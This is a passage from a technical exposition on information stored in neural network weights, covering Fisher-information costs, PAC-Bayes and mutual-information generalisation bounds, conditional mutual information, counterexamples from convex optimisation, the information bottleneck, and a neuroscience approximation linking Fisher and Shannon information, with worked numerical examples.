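Replacing H with F still changes the answer. For the two-weight ReLU network with a = b = 2, a training set of 1,000 copies of its one example, and β = s = 1, the log term is 3.88 nats with H and 2.48 with F. The 1 inside the logarithm, which comes from P, keeps the term finite although F has a zero eigenvalue. Keeping only the diagonal of either matrix raises the term to 4.27 nats, because this stores the two weights independently, as Hinton and van Camp did, although it is mostly their product that matters.

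"Where Is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?" gives a different formula for the noise covariance, (β/2)(H + β/(2λ²)·I)⁻¹, where λ is the s used here and H is the Hessian of the summed loss, N times the one used here. The factor of 2 appears because Achille and colleagues leave the ½ out of their expansions. Their β is therefore equivalent to a β half as large here, and each direction of high curvature takes ½ log 2 = 0.35 nats more to store. Their printed formula also subtracts d where the derivation gives d/2. Neither difference matters for comparing networks with the same d, β and s, but both change the number itself. In their paper on learning tasks, Achille and colleagues keep the ½ and find that the best covariance tends to (β/N)F⁻¹ as P widens.

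### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, with N = 1000 and β = s = 1. The loss has curvature 10 along one weight (the stiff one) and 0.001 along the other (the soft one).

| | Stiff weight | Soft weight |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature h | 10 | 0.001 |
| c = s²N·h/β | 10,000 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the best noise | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| ½ log(1 + c) | 4.61 | 0.35 |
| Trace term | −0.50 | −0.25 |
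| Cost in nats, without the norm term | 4.11 | 0.10 |

The information in the weights is 4.20 nats plus half the squared norm of the weights, and about 98% of the 4.20 comes from the stiff weight. The log term for each weight is the log of the ratio of P's width to Q's width. For the stiff weight this ratio is 100, whose log is 4.61, so the training data have in effect narrowed the weight to one of about a hundred distinguishable values. For the soft weight, the data have narrowed the range only from 1 to 0.71. The two weights would be equally complex if complexity were measured by counting parameters.

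### Half a log N per stiff direction

When cᵢ is large, ½ log(1 + cᵢ) is close to ½ log N + ½ log(s²hᵢ/β), so each stiff direction adds ½ log N to the cost. More data determine a weight more precisely. With four times as many examples, the best noise is half as wide, and the weight takes one more bit (0.69 nats) to store.

If all d directions are stiff, the total number of bits needed to store the weights grows as (d/2) log N, which is the classical length of a model's parameters in Rissanen's theory of description length. One can derive it by rounding each parameter to a precision of about 1/√N, since finer digits would describe only sampling noise. Fisher information corrects this rule by assigning more bits to directions that affect the outputs strongly and fewer to directions that affect them weakly.

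A direction contributes significantly to the storage total only once its curvature exceeds about β/(s²N), so more directions matter as the amount of data grows. In the worked example, raising N from a thousand to a million increases the information needed to store the stiff weight from 4.11 to 7.56 nats, and the soft weight from 0.10 to 2.95. A direction with zero curvature never contributes, however large N is, so the classical d/2 is wrong for models in which F has zero eigenvalues.

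The (d/2) log N rule gives implausibly long description lengths for large networks. For the small Inception network trained on CIFAR-10, it gives 8.9 million nats, almost 80 times the 115,000 nats needed to record every label directly, even if the labels were random. Achille and colleagues accept that the description length of typical networks far exceeds that of their labels, and argue for looking at how it changes with β instead of its absolute value. This is reasonable for comparing networks, but it gives up the interpretation of the number as the length of an economical code.

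### How the cost depends on P

The cost depends on s as well as on the network. If s is too small, the norm term ‖w‖²/(2s²) is very large, and if s is large, every direction with non-zero curvature adds log s to the cost. The next table adds a comparison model with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and leaves out the norm terms.

| s | Cost with curvatures 10 and 0.001 | Cost with curvatures 10 and 0.1 | Difference |
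|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 5.92 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 8.22 | 10.51 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 12.82 | 15.12 | 2.30 |

Both costs grow without limit, but their difference approaches 2.30 nats, which is half the difference between the two log-determinants. So for a very wide P, only differences in the log-determinant of F are meaningful, and only if the two matrices have the same number of non-zero eigenvalues. Otherwise the costs contain different multiples of log s, and their difference diverges too.

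Achille and colleagues point out that the wide limit doesn't affect the choice of Q under the trade-off, because the diverging constant doesn't depend on Q. The limit does make any guarantee on test loss useless. Achille and Soatto use a different P, uniform in the logarithm of each weight's size, and have a similar problem. Its total probability is infinite, so their cost contains an arbitrary constant.

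A Gaussian centered at zero is a convenient choice for P. If P is instead the average of Q over the distribution of training sets D, the expected amount of information needed to store the weights is Shannon's mutual information I(w;D), the smallest value that any P can give.

### Log-determinant or trace?

The derivation leads to a log-determinant, but most experiments report the trace of F, which is far easier to compute. Because the logarithm is concave, the two are related by an inequality:

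½ Σᵢ log(1 + s²N·fᵢ/β) ≤ (d/2) log(1 + s²N·Tr(F)/(βd)),

where fᵢ are the eigenvalues of F. A small trace therefore guarantees a small log term. Achille and Soatto prove a bound of the same kind for their own P, in which the information in the weights is at most a constant plus d/2 times the sum of the logarithms of the squared weight norm and the trace of H.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if all eigenvalues are the same, and in networks they differ greatly. For a network with 100 weights, N = 1000 and β = s = 1, the log term is 345 nats if F has a hundred eigenvalues of 1, but 5.8 nats if it has a single eigenvalue of 100. The bound is 345 nats in both cases. In the worked example, doubling the stiff curvature from 10 to 20 almost doubles the trace but adds only 0.35 nats to the cost.

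The trace is the right quantity only when every cᵢ is much smaller than 1. Then log(1 + cᵢ) ≈ cᵢ, and the log term is approximately s²N·Tr(F)/(2β). This happens when P is narrow or when β is large, which means tolerating a lot of noise in the weights. Otherwise a few large eigenvalues dominate the trace, while the log-determinant adds up contributions from many small ones. Balsubramani concludes that the log-determinant is the measure of flatness that follows from an information argument, and that the largest eigenvalue alone misses most of it.

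### The PAC-Bayes bound

The information in the weights matters for generalisation because of a theorem. Suppose that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1 and that the examples are independent draws from one source. Fix P before seeing the data and choose β > ½ and a small failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every Q satisfies

test loss of Q ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2β)) · [ E_Q[L_D(w)] + (β/N)(KL(Q, P) + log(1/δ)) ].

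Achille and colleagues take this form of the PAC-Bayes bound from the learning theorist David McAllester. Apart from the log(1/δ) term, the expression in square brackets is the trade-off above divided by N, so minimising the trade-off minimises the bound. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one has to clip and rescale it before applying the bound. The bound covers a network with noise in its weights and doesn't directly apply to the noiseless network that people use in practice.

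The guarantee is good for the two-weight example. Suppose both weights equal 1, which makes KL(Q, P) 5.20 nats. Suppose also that the training loss at w is zero and δ = 0.05. The noise adds 0.00075 to the average training loss, and with β = 1 the bound on the test loss is 0.018.

A real network needs a much larger KL(Q, P) than an informative bound allows. Balsubramani uses another common version of the theorem, in which the gap is at most the square root of (KL(Q, P) + log(N/δ))/(2(N − 1)). The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With 50,000 training images, KL(Q, P) therefore has to stay below about 100,000 nats. Balsubramani's example, an image classifier called Wide-ResNet-28-2, has 1.47 million weights, so the limit is 0.07 nats per weight.

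Balsubramani shows that a Gaussian P with the same width in every direction can't meet this budget unless the curvature is almost the same in all 1.47 million directions. The arithmetic mean of the inverse curvatures divided by their geometric mean has to be below 1.15. If half the directions were three times as curved as the other half, this ratio would already be too high. In trained networks, the largest eigenvalues of H that Balsubramani measured ranged from 0.3 to 81, and every network also had negative eigenvalues. The rank of F is at most 450,000 (nine per training image), so at least 69% of its eigenvalues are zero.

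This argument makes the bound look a little worse than it is, because it makes the covariance of Q proportional to H⁻¹ and leaves out the I/s² term. Flat directions then receive noise far wider than P, which adds a lot to the bound. With the optimal covariance, they would add nothing.

But the optimal covariance doesn't fix the bound, because the norm term also counts toward the budget. Keeping ‖w‖²/(2s²) below 100,000 nats for 1.47 million weights requires s to be at least 2.7 times the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight. Q would then add noise of that size in every direction that is flat according to F, but F describes only the effect of small changes. A network that still works after a tiny step in some direction will probably fail after a step several times larger than its weights.

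*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) supports this reading. It studies the same kind of Gaussian noise as a way of estimating a network's uncertainty, called the Laplace approximation. Networks with weights drawn from this Gaussian are known to fit their data badly. Miani's explanation is that the sets of weights that give the same function are curved, while a Gaussian spreads along straight lines that leave them.

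### Better choices of P

A better P would put more probability near the weights that training finds. The smallest change that helps is to fit its width to the data. Hinton and van Camp fitted the mean and variance of P during training, called it "a funny kind of prior", and ignored the extra message length needed to send those two numbers. That length is small. By a standard argument, choosing s from a fixed list of a hundred values adds only log 100 = 4.6 nats to the bound.

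Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on the sample size, the confidence level and the distribution of training loss among networks drawn at random from P. The geometry of weight space has no separate effect. On this view, a flat minimum helps because it takes up more of P's probability than a sharp one, and ½ log det(I + s²N·F/β) estimates how much.

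The required probability can be tiny. If P gives a share m of its probability to networks with almost no training error, restricting P to those networks gives a Q with KL(Q, P) = log(1/m). With 50,000 examples, the square-root bound keeps the gap within 10% if the KL is at most about 1,000 nats, so a share of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is enough. Picard-Weibel and colleagues illustrate this with 500 examples and two classifiers, one that makes no errors and one that is wrong half the time. If P gives each classifier probability ½, the bound is 6.2%. If P instead puts all its probability on a single classifier with 10% errors, the bound is 15.5%, although the average error under P is lower.

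The usual way to obtain a good P for a deep network is to train on part of the data, centre P on the result, and apply the bound to the rest. Recent work questions what this explains. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that the resulting guarantees are usually close to those from training on the first part and using the second as an ordinary test set. A tight bound also needs a narrow P, which keeps Q almost where P is, so little learning happens in the second stage. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) had already made this objection after comparing such bounds with a simple test-set bound on P itself. KL(Q, P) is small in these cases because most of what the network learned is already in P, so it measures the complexity of the last stage of training rather than of the network.

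One can also match the shape of P to the curvature. Balsubramani shows that the part of the cost due to uneven curvature vanishes if the covariance of P is proportional to H⁻¹, and the rest depends on the distance between the trained weights and the centre of P. But H⁻¹ depends on the data, so one has to estimate it from held-out examples or account for the dependence in the bound.

Miani treats the directions in which F is zero separately. For a model that is linear in its weights, the exact Gaussian Q has the same width as P in those directions, so they add nothing to the log-determinant, and the information needed to store the weights doesn't have to grow with their number. Miani derives a tight bound for linear models but calls it "cheating", and leaves the extension to real networks as future work.

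Another option is to apply the bound to something smaller than the weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to the choice of a prompt, the text that instructs a language model, with the model's weights fixed. The bound can still be vacuous if P is uninformative. Under a uniform P over prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, encoding one prompt takes 1,082 nats, which is too many for a useful bound from a few hundred examples. The paper therefore uses a more informative P.

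### Does the cost rise with what a network learns?

A measure of stored information should rise as a network learns more. Achille and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the smaller one, they trained a three-layer fully connected network to separate two classes of points in the plane, and computed F directly from its definition. The log-determinant of F rose during training as the boundary between the classes became more complicated, with small bumps when the network learned a new feature of the boundary.

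This agrees with the storage interpretation, but it comes from one small network, and other things also change during training. For example, weights usually grow, and larger weights in one layer make the outputs more sensitive to the weights in the other layers. The height of the curve also depends on any constant added to the diagonal of F to keep the logarithm finite.

The larger experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights. Achille and colleagues trained it with SGD on only the first k classes of CIFAR-10 and measured the trace of F at the end. The trace was larger for networks that had learned more classes. They had predicted this on the grounds that a dataset with two classes contains less information than one with ten, and they suggest that the information in the weights therefore reflects the content of the task. (They also varied the batch size,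 which changes the trace even when the task stays the same.)

The result has at least two other possible explanations. First, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a two-class network sees 10,000 images and a ten-class network sees 50,000. Over the same number of epochs, the two-class network also takes a fifth as many SGD steps. Second, the trace depends on how uncertain the network is. The predictions enter F through the matrix S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose trace is 0.5 when a network is undecided between two classes, 0.9 when it is undecided between ten, and close to zero when it is confident. Two classes are easier to tell apart than ten, so a two-class network will usually be more confident, which alone would make its F smaller. Comparing networks at equal training loss and equal N would separate these effects from the amount of information stored.

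## Shannon information between the weights and the training data

Averaged over training sets, the information in the weights is at least Shannon's mutual information I(w;D), for any reference distribution P.

### The cheapest reference distribution

With Q(w) again standing for the average of Q(w|D) over training sets, multiplying and dividing by Q(w) inside the logarithm splits the expected cost in two:

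E_D[ KL(Q(w|D), P) ] = E[ log( Q(w|D)/Q(w) ) ] + E[ log( Q(w)/P(w) ) ] = I(w;D) + KL(Q(w), P).

Only the last term contains P. It is never negative and is zero exactly when P equals Q(w), so the minimum over P is I(w;D). Achille and colleagues state this as a proposition, and Xu and Raginsky (2017) rely on the same identity in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*.

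In the earlier example, where a single weight is 0 after one training set and 1 after the other, a bad P increases the average number of nats needed to store the weight. The best P gives each value probability ½, and storing the weight then takes log 2 = 0.69 nats. If P instead gives 0 a probability of 90%, storing a 0 takes 0.11 nats and storing a 1 takes 2.30, an average of 1.20. The extra 0.51 nats is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time.

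Averaged over training sets, the Gaussian cost computed from Fisher information is therefore at least as large as the Shannon information I(w;D) between the same noisy weights and the training data. For a single training set, the cost can be larger or smaller than I(w;D).

Finding Q(w) requires more than one training run. For the small Inception network, one would need to collect many independent sets of 50,000 labelled photographs, train a network on each, and then estimate a probability density in 1.6 million dimensions.

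### The bound on the generalisation gap

I(w;D) is worth this trouble because it limits the generalisation gap. The theorem needs the loss not to have heavy tails. A random quantity U is σ-subgaussian if log E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which holds with equality for a Gaussian of standard deviation σ. Any quantity between 0 and 1 is subgaussian with σ = ½. Xu and Raginsky prove that if the loss of every fixed w on a random example is σ-subgaussian, then

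|expected gap| ≤ √( 2σ² · I(w;D) / N ).

For classification error, the right-hand side is √(I(w;D)/(2N)), which is almost the square-root PAC-Bayes bound with I(w;D) in place of KL(Q, P). With 50,000 images, the limits are therefore the same as for that bound. I(w;D) must be at most 1,000 nats to guarantee a gap of no more than ten percentage points, and below 100,000 nats to guarantee anything. Conversely, a training procedure with an expected gap of 90 points, like the one Zhang and colleagues saw with random labels, must store at least 81,000 nats about its training set in the weights.

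The proof compares two ways of pairing weights with data. In the real pairing, w comes from training on D. In the scrambled pairing, w comes from training on some other, independent set. I(w;D) is the KL divergence from the real pairing to the scrambled one, so if it is small, the two are hard to tell apart, and no well-behaved function of w and D can have very different averages under them. Donsker and Varadhan's formula makes this precise. For any function f,

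I(w;D) ≥ E_real[f] − log E_scrambled[exp(f)].

Let L(w) be the loss on new data and take f = λ(L(w) − L_D(w)). Under the real pairing, the average of f is λ times the expected gap. Under the scrambled pairing, D is new data as far as w is concerned, so L_D(w) is an average of N independent losses with mean L(w). Averaging N independent losses makes the result subgaussian with constant σ/√N, so the second term is at most λ²σ²/(2N). This gives

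I(w;D) ≥ λ·gap − λ²σ²/(2N).

The choice λ = N·gap/σ² makes the right-hand side as large as possible, namely N·gap²/(2σ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

The result concerns an average over training sets, and a procedure that stores little on average can still store a great deal about a few of them. Xu and Raginsky therefore need more examples for a guarantee about individual runs. To keep the gap below α with probability at least 1 − δ, they require N to be at least (8σ²/α²)(I(w;D)/δ + log(2/δ)), so 99% confidence multiplies the information term by 100.

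Achille and colleagues also consider penalising information directly during training. Minimising N·E[L_D] + β·I(w;D) requires the unknown distribution of training sets, so they replace I(w;D) with an upper bound, the expected KL(Q, P) for a fixed P. The minimiser is the Gibbs algorithm, which draws w with probability density proportional to P(w)·exp(−N·L_D(w)/β). For losses between 0 and 1, its expected gap is at most 1/(2β). With β = 10 that is 5 percentage points, for any N and any number of weights. They point out that sampling from this distribution isn't practical for a real deep network.

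### Why the information can be infinite

Suppose the data are N = 100 numbers from a Gaussian with unit variance and unknown mean, and training returns their average as the only weight w. The loss on a number z is (w − z)². Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) show in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* that the expected gap between test and training loss is exactly 2/N, or 0.02.

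I(w;D) is nevertheless infinite. Across training sets, w has variance 1/N = 0.01, but each training set determines w exactly, to infinitely many digits. I(w;D) is also infinite for any other model with continuous weights whose final values are a fixed function of continuous data.

Adding Gaussian noise of variance v to the average makes the information finite. The total variance of w is then 1/N + v, of which v remains once D is known, so

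I(w;D) = ½ log( (1/N + v)/v ) = ½ log( 1 + 1/(Nv) ).

With v = 0.01, the noise is as large as the natural variation of the average, so the information is ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats.

| Noise variance v | I(w;D) in nats | Loss added by the noise | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 2.31 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.02 |

In this problem, the noise adds v to both the training loss and the loss on new data, so the gap between them stays at 0.02 in every row. The information falls from infinity to almost zero as the noise increases.

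On a computer the information is finite even without noise, because weights have a limited number of digits, but the limit is too large to be useful. Xu and Raginsky note that I(w;D) can't exceed the entropy of w. With 32 bits per weight, that entropy can be as high as 22 nats per weight, or 37 million nats for the small Inception network. A useful bound would need I(w;D) to be about a thousand nats.

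Bu and colleagues avoid the infinity by measuring the information that w carries about one example at a time, I(w;zᵢ). For the noiseless average this is ½ log(N/(N−1)), or 0.005 nats when N = 100, because the other 99 numbers act as noise. They prove that the resulting bound is never worse than the one based on the whole training set. The theorem of Xu and Raginsky wouldn't apply directly here even if noise were added to the average, because squared error with Gaussian data isn't subgaussian for every w. Bu and colleagues prove their theorem under a weaker condition.

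For this example their bound comes to about 0.14, seven times the true gap. It also shrinks more slowly than the gap, as 1/√N rather than 1/N. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) observes that researchers usually attribute the slower rate to the square root in the theorem, since the information itself falls as 1/N.

### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, attribute infinite I(w;D) to the data. A single example from a continuous distribution contains infinitely many nats, so a training procedure that reveals one of its examples has infinite I(w;D), even though revealing one example can't harm generalisation much.

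Their remedy starts with N pairs of examples. For each pair, a fair coin toss Uᵢ decides which example goes into the training set, and the other is left out. After training, they measure how much the weights reveal about the coin tosses to someone who can already see all 2N examples. This conditional mutual information, or CMI, is I(w;U | the 2N examples). It can't exceed N log 2 nats, or one bit per training example, and a procedure that reveals k of its examples and nothing about the rest has a CMI of k bits. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(2·CMI/N), with CMI in nats.

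CMI works for some problems where I(w;D) does not, such as learning a threshold, the rule that answers "yes" to every number above some cutoff. Classical theory guarantees that this rule generalises. But Steinke and Zakynthinou cite a proof that, for any procedure that returns a threshold consistent with its training data, some distribution makes I(w;D) grow without limit as the set of possible numbers grows. They bound CMI with classical arguments. For instance, if a procedure's output depends on only k of the training examples, its CMI is at most k log(2N).

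CMI doesn't give a useful bound for the sample mean, though. Someone who sees all 200 numbers and the exact average of 100 of them can in principle work out which 100 were used, because no two selections have the same average. The CMI therefore takes its maximum value, 69 nats, and the bound is 1.2 however many numbers one collects, even ignoring that squared error has no upper limit. *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020) notes this failure and asks whether the conditioning causes it. In this example the simpler quantity I(w;zᵢ) does better.

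CMI also still involves measuring the information in a very long list of weights. Several researchers therefore use only the network's outputs. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) derives bounds from the information in a network's predictions. Others use only the losses, or only the difference between the losses on the two examples in each pair. The predictions are a function of the weights, so they can't contain more information about the coin tosses than the weights do. They are also much easier to handle numerically. But these quantities measure only the information in the outputs, and the weights can contain more.

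### Noise along the training path

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to the weights after each SGD update, instead of at the end of training. In 2018, Pensia, Jog and Loh bounded the information that the resulting weights contain about the training data by adding up the most that each step can contribute.

A bound of this kind follows from the identity at the start of this section. Let the reference distribution for a step be a Gaussian centred on the weights before the step. If the gradient is never longer than G, the learning rate is η and the noise has variance v in each weight, the step moves the centre by at most ηG and reveals at most η²G²/(2v) nats about the training data. By the chain rule for mutual information, these bounds can be summed over the steps. With G = 1, η = 0.01 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, each step reveals at most half a nat, and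 10,000 steps reveal at most 5,000. For 50,000 images, Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap in accuracy is then 22 percentage points.

The number of weights doesn't appear in this calculation, but it determines whether the network still works with the added noise. For the small Inception network, noise of that size moves the weights a distance of about 13 at every step, while the gradient moves them by at most 0.01. Informative guarantees therefore need less noise and a more careful estimate of how much information each step reveals about the training data. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) cites several papers that obtained non-trivial guarantees this way for Langevin dynamics on overparametrised image classifiers.

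Ordinary SGD has no such noise. Neu and colleagues handled it in 2021 with an imaginary noisy copy. As Balsubramani describes the construction, the copy takes its gradients from the real SGD path and adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The gap of the real network is then at most

gap of the noisy copy + change in test loss due to the noise + change in training loss due to the noise.

More noise lowers the first term, which depends on the information in the weights, and raises the other two. As in the Gaussian calculation, a flat minimum allows more noise for the same increase in training loss, so curvature also matters in Shannon-based bounds that use noise to make the information finite.

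### Convex problems where the bounds fail

Stochastic convex optimisation is a clean test of these methods. The loss is a convex function of the weights that changes at a rate of at most L, and the weights stay within a ball of radius R. Gradient descent with suitable settings then provably has an expected gap of order LR/√N, regardless of the number of weights. Haghifam and colleagues asked whether information-based bounds can reproduce this guarantee.

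They show that the bounds can stay constant as N grows, even though the true generalization gap falls as 1/√N. Their construction uses data made of random bits, with so many coordinates that some are zero in every training example. They chose the loss so that gradient descent moves the weights noticeably in exactly those coordinates, so the trained weights reveal which coordinates they are. CMI is defined using pairs of examples, with a coin toss deciding which example in each pair is used for training. An example with a 1 in any of the all-zero coordinates can't have been in the training set, which reveals almost every coin toss. CMI is therefore proportional to N, and the bound doesn't shrink.

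Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not fix this. The number of coordinates grows as 2ᴺ, so noise large enough to hide the list causes a large total change in the loss. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no noise level works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution, and that the corresponding PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problem. However, the construction is extremely artificial, since it needs about 2 × 10³⁴ weights for N = 100 examples.

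*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difficulty isn't specific to gradient descent. For a simple convex problem, every procedure that reliably comes within ε of the best possible loss has a CMI of order at least 1/ε² on some data distribution. The best procedures need only about 1/ε² examples, so at that sample size CMI/N is a constant, and so is the bound on the gap. Livni's *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) had proved that I(w;D) must grow with the number of weights in such problems. That growth could have come from storing one example to very high precision and forgetting the rest, but the CMI result rules this out. Attias and colleagues also construct an adversary that correctly identifies a constant fraction of the training examples from the weights.

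*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) uses a simple case to show how accurate learning can reveal which examples were used for training without harming generalisation. Each example z is a vector of length 1 with d random entries of ±1/√d, the loss is −⟨w, z⟩ plus a penalty on the length of w, and training returns the average of the N training examples. Each training example makes up 1/N of this average, so its inner product with w is about 1/N larger than a new example's. Both inner products also fluctuate by about 1/√(Nd).

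With N = 100 and d = 100, the difference and the fluctuation are both 0.01, so it is hard to tell which examples were in the training set. With d = 10,000, the fluctuation is only 0.001, and one can identify practically every training example. The CMI is then at its maximum of 69 nats, and the version of the bound that Haghifam and colleagues derived for convex problems, LR√(8·CMI/N), gives 2.4. The gap equals the difference, so it is 0.01 in both cases. One can thus identify the entire training set of a high-dimensional model from many tiny traces that together hardly affect the loss.

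Low Shannon information therefore guarantees a small generalisation gap, but the gap can also be small when the information is high. This matters for Fisher information too, because even a perfect estimate of I(w;D) could certify that a network generalises but not that it fails to.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that these failures come from measuring the information in the wrong object. They project the trained weights onto a random space with very few dimensions and add noise to the result. Their bound is the CMI term for this compressed model, plus the difference between its generalization gap and the original model's. The counterexamples of Attias and colleagues rely on a number of weights that grows quickly with N, and projection removes that dependence.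 On those problems, and on Livni's, the new bound is at most 8LR/√N, and projecting onto a single dimension is enough to achieve this.

This shows that CMI can be compatible with the correct rate, but it is less clear whether CMI explains the rate. In the convex problem with loss −L⟨w, z⟩, the gap is L times the inner product of w with the error of the sample average. The length of w is at most R, and the error of the average is about 1/√N, so the expected gap is at most LR/√N for every procedure. This one-line argument gives a better constant and doesn't use information.

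Sefidgaran and colleagues also use the compressed model to argue that memorisation isn't necessary for generalisation. For any procedure, they can construct a companion with nearly the same generalisation gap whose training examples no adversary can trace. This doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues, whose theorem concerns accurate procedures with weights of bounded size. The companion's weights can be far larger, and a small gap doesn't make it accurate, since a model that ignores its data has no gap either.

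Another possible way around this problem was to measure only the differences between losses, which reveal less than the weights. The lower bounds of Attias and colleagues don't apply to these differences, because discarding part of the output can only reduce the information. Yueksel mostly ruled this approach out in October 2026. For a family of linear models that includes logistic regression with a squared penalty, every procedure that is accurate across the family at the optimal sample size has loss differences that reveal on the order of N bits on some distribution. The standard bound based on loss differences therefore doesn't go to zero either, even though the gap does.

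Yueksel's explanation is that the bound scales the information by the largest possible loss difference, whereas typical differences are much smaller, of order ε. Scaling by their typical size brings the bound back to the right order on average, but then it does no better than the typical size itself, which involves no information at all. The theorem is about orders of magnitude, so it doesn't determine how loose the bound would be in a given experiment. In one case with explicit constants, the lower bound is about 0.0004 bits per pair and the upper bound about 7. The theorem needs far less extreme models than the construction of Haghifam and colleagues, since about 32 times as many weights as examples is enough in many cases.

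These lower bounds are all worst-case results, in which the bad distribution may depend on the training procedure. None of them shows that photographs are a bad distribution for SGD.

### Information in the activations

A different line of work applies Shannon's measure to a network's activations, the signals that its layers produce for an input. This gives the information that a layer T carries about the input x, written I(x;T), and about the label y, written I(T;y). Under the information bottleneck principle of Naftali Tishby and colleagues, a good representation keeps the information about the input that is relevant to the label and discards the rest. This amounts to minimising I(x;T) − β·I(T;y).

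Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that SGD does this by itself. They trained small networks with up to seven hidden layers, the widest with 12 units, on a yes/no task with 4,096 possible inputs. The activation function was tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, they sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal intervals and counted how often each combination occurred, repeating this for 50 random initialisations. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the labels, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which they lost information about the inputs. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

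The difficulty is again that a trained network is a deterministic function. If a layer maps different inputs to different activations, it retains all the information about them, whatever its weights. The estimate can fall only because different activations land in the same interval. Suppose a tanh unit's input is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and then multiplied by a weight a. With a = 1, the activations spread over most of the intervals, and the estimate is about 3.1 nats. With a = 100, 98% of them fall in the two outermost intervals, and the estimate is 0.8 nats. In both cases, one could still recover the input exactly from the activation. Weights tend to grow during training, which would make tanh units appear to compress their input even though the layer retains the same information in principle. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so larger weights don't push its activations together in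 this way.

Saxe and colleagues raised this objection in 2018. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues reported that they reproduced the original result on small networks with a different estimator, but that how the information changed during training depended strongly on the activation function. The result also depends on the estimator, through the width of the intervals or the amount of noise one assumes.

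Gabrié and colleagues tried to avoid the estimation problem by using a formula from statistical physics that gives the information in large networks. The formula requires nearly independent random weight matrices, so they trained only part of each matrix and used synthetic data. They also had to assume a little noise in each layer to keep the information finite, a choice they call "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". They concluded that in this setting the relationship between compression and generalisation "remains elusive".

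Achille and colleagues instead add the noise to the weights. They define the effective information in a layer as the information about the input that its activations retain when Gaussian noise with covariance βF⁻¹ is added to the weights. The noise is large in the directions that hardly affect the network's output, so it erases details of the input that the layer carries but the network doesn't use. Under their approximations, the effective information falls when the Fisher information in the weights falls, but its value still depends on the choice of β, which sets the amount of noise.

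## The approximation that connects Fisher and Shannon information

Computing F takes only one trained network, but I(w;D) requires a distribution over training sets. To relate the two, Achille and colleagues used a formula from neuroscience. Brunel and Nadal (1998), in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding*, showed that the mutual information between a stimulus and the activity of a large array of neurons is closely related to Fisher information.

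### The formula and a simple test

Let x be a stimulus described by k numbers, and r the response of the neurons. The mutual information is the uncertainty about x before seeing the response, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

I(x;r) = entropy(x) − entropy(x|r).

With many neurons, the response confines x to a small region around its true value. The remaining uncertainty is then close to a Gaussian with covariance F_x⁻¹, where F_x is the Fisher information of the response about the stimulus. Its definition is that of F, with the stimulus in place of the weights and the response in place of the label. A Gaussian with this covariance has entropy ½ log((2πe)ᵏ/det F_x), so

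I(x;r) ≈ entropy(x) + ½ E_x[log det F_x] − (k/2) log(2πe).

We can test this with a number μ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and observed with Gaussian noise of variance 1/F_μ. The noise precision F_μ is also the Fisher information of the observation about μ. The exact mutual information is ½ log(1 + F_μ). The approximation gives ½ log F_μ, because the entropy of μ cancels its last term.

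| Precision F_μ | Exact information (nats) | Approximation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.308 | 2.303 |
| 10 | 1.199 | 1.151 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | −1.151 |

The approximation is very accurate when the observation is precise, but it is useless when the observation is weak. In the last row it is negative, which is impossible for mutual information. The missing 1 is the precision of the prior on μ. Huang and Zhang (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding*, restore this term by adding the curvature of the prior's log-density to F_x, which makes the formula exact when all the distributions are Gaussian.

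The correction matters most in high dimensions. Suppose a stimulus consists of two independent numbers, each with variance 1, and 100 neurons respond only to the first, with unit noise. The exact information is ½ log 101 = 2.31 nats. But F_x has a zero eigenvalue, so its determinant is zero and the uncorrected formula gives minus infinity.

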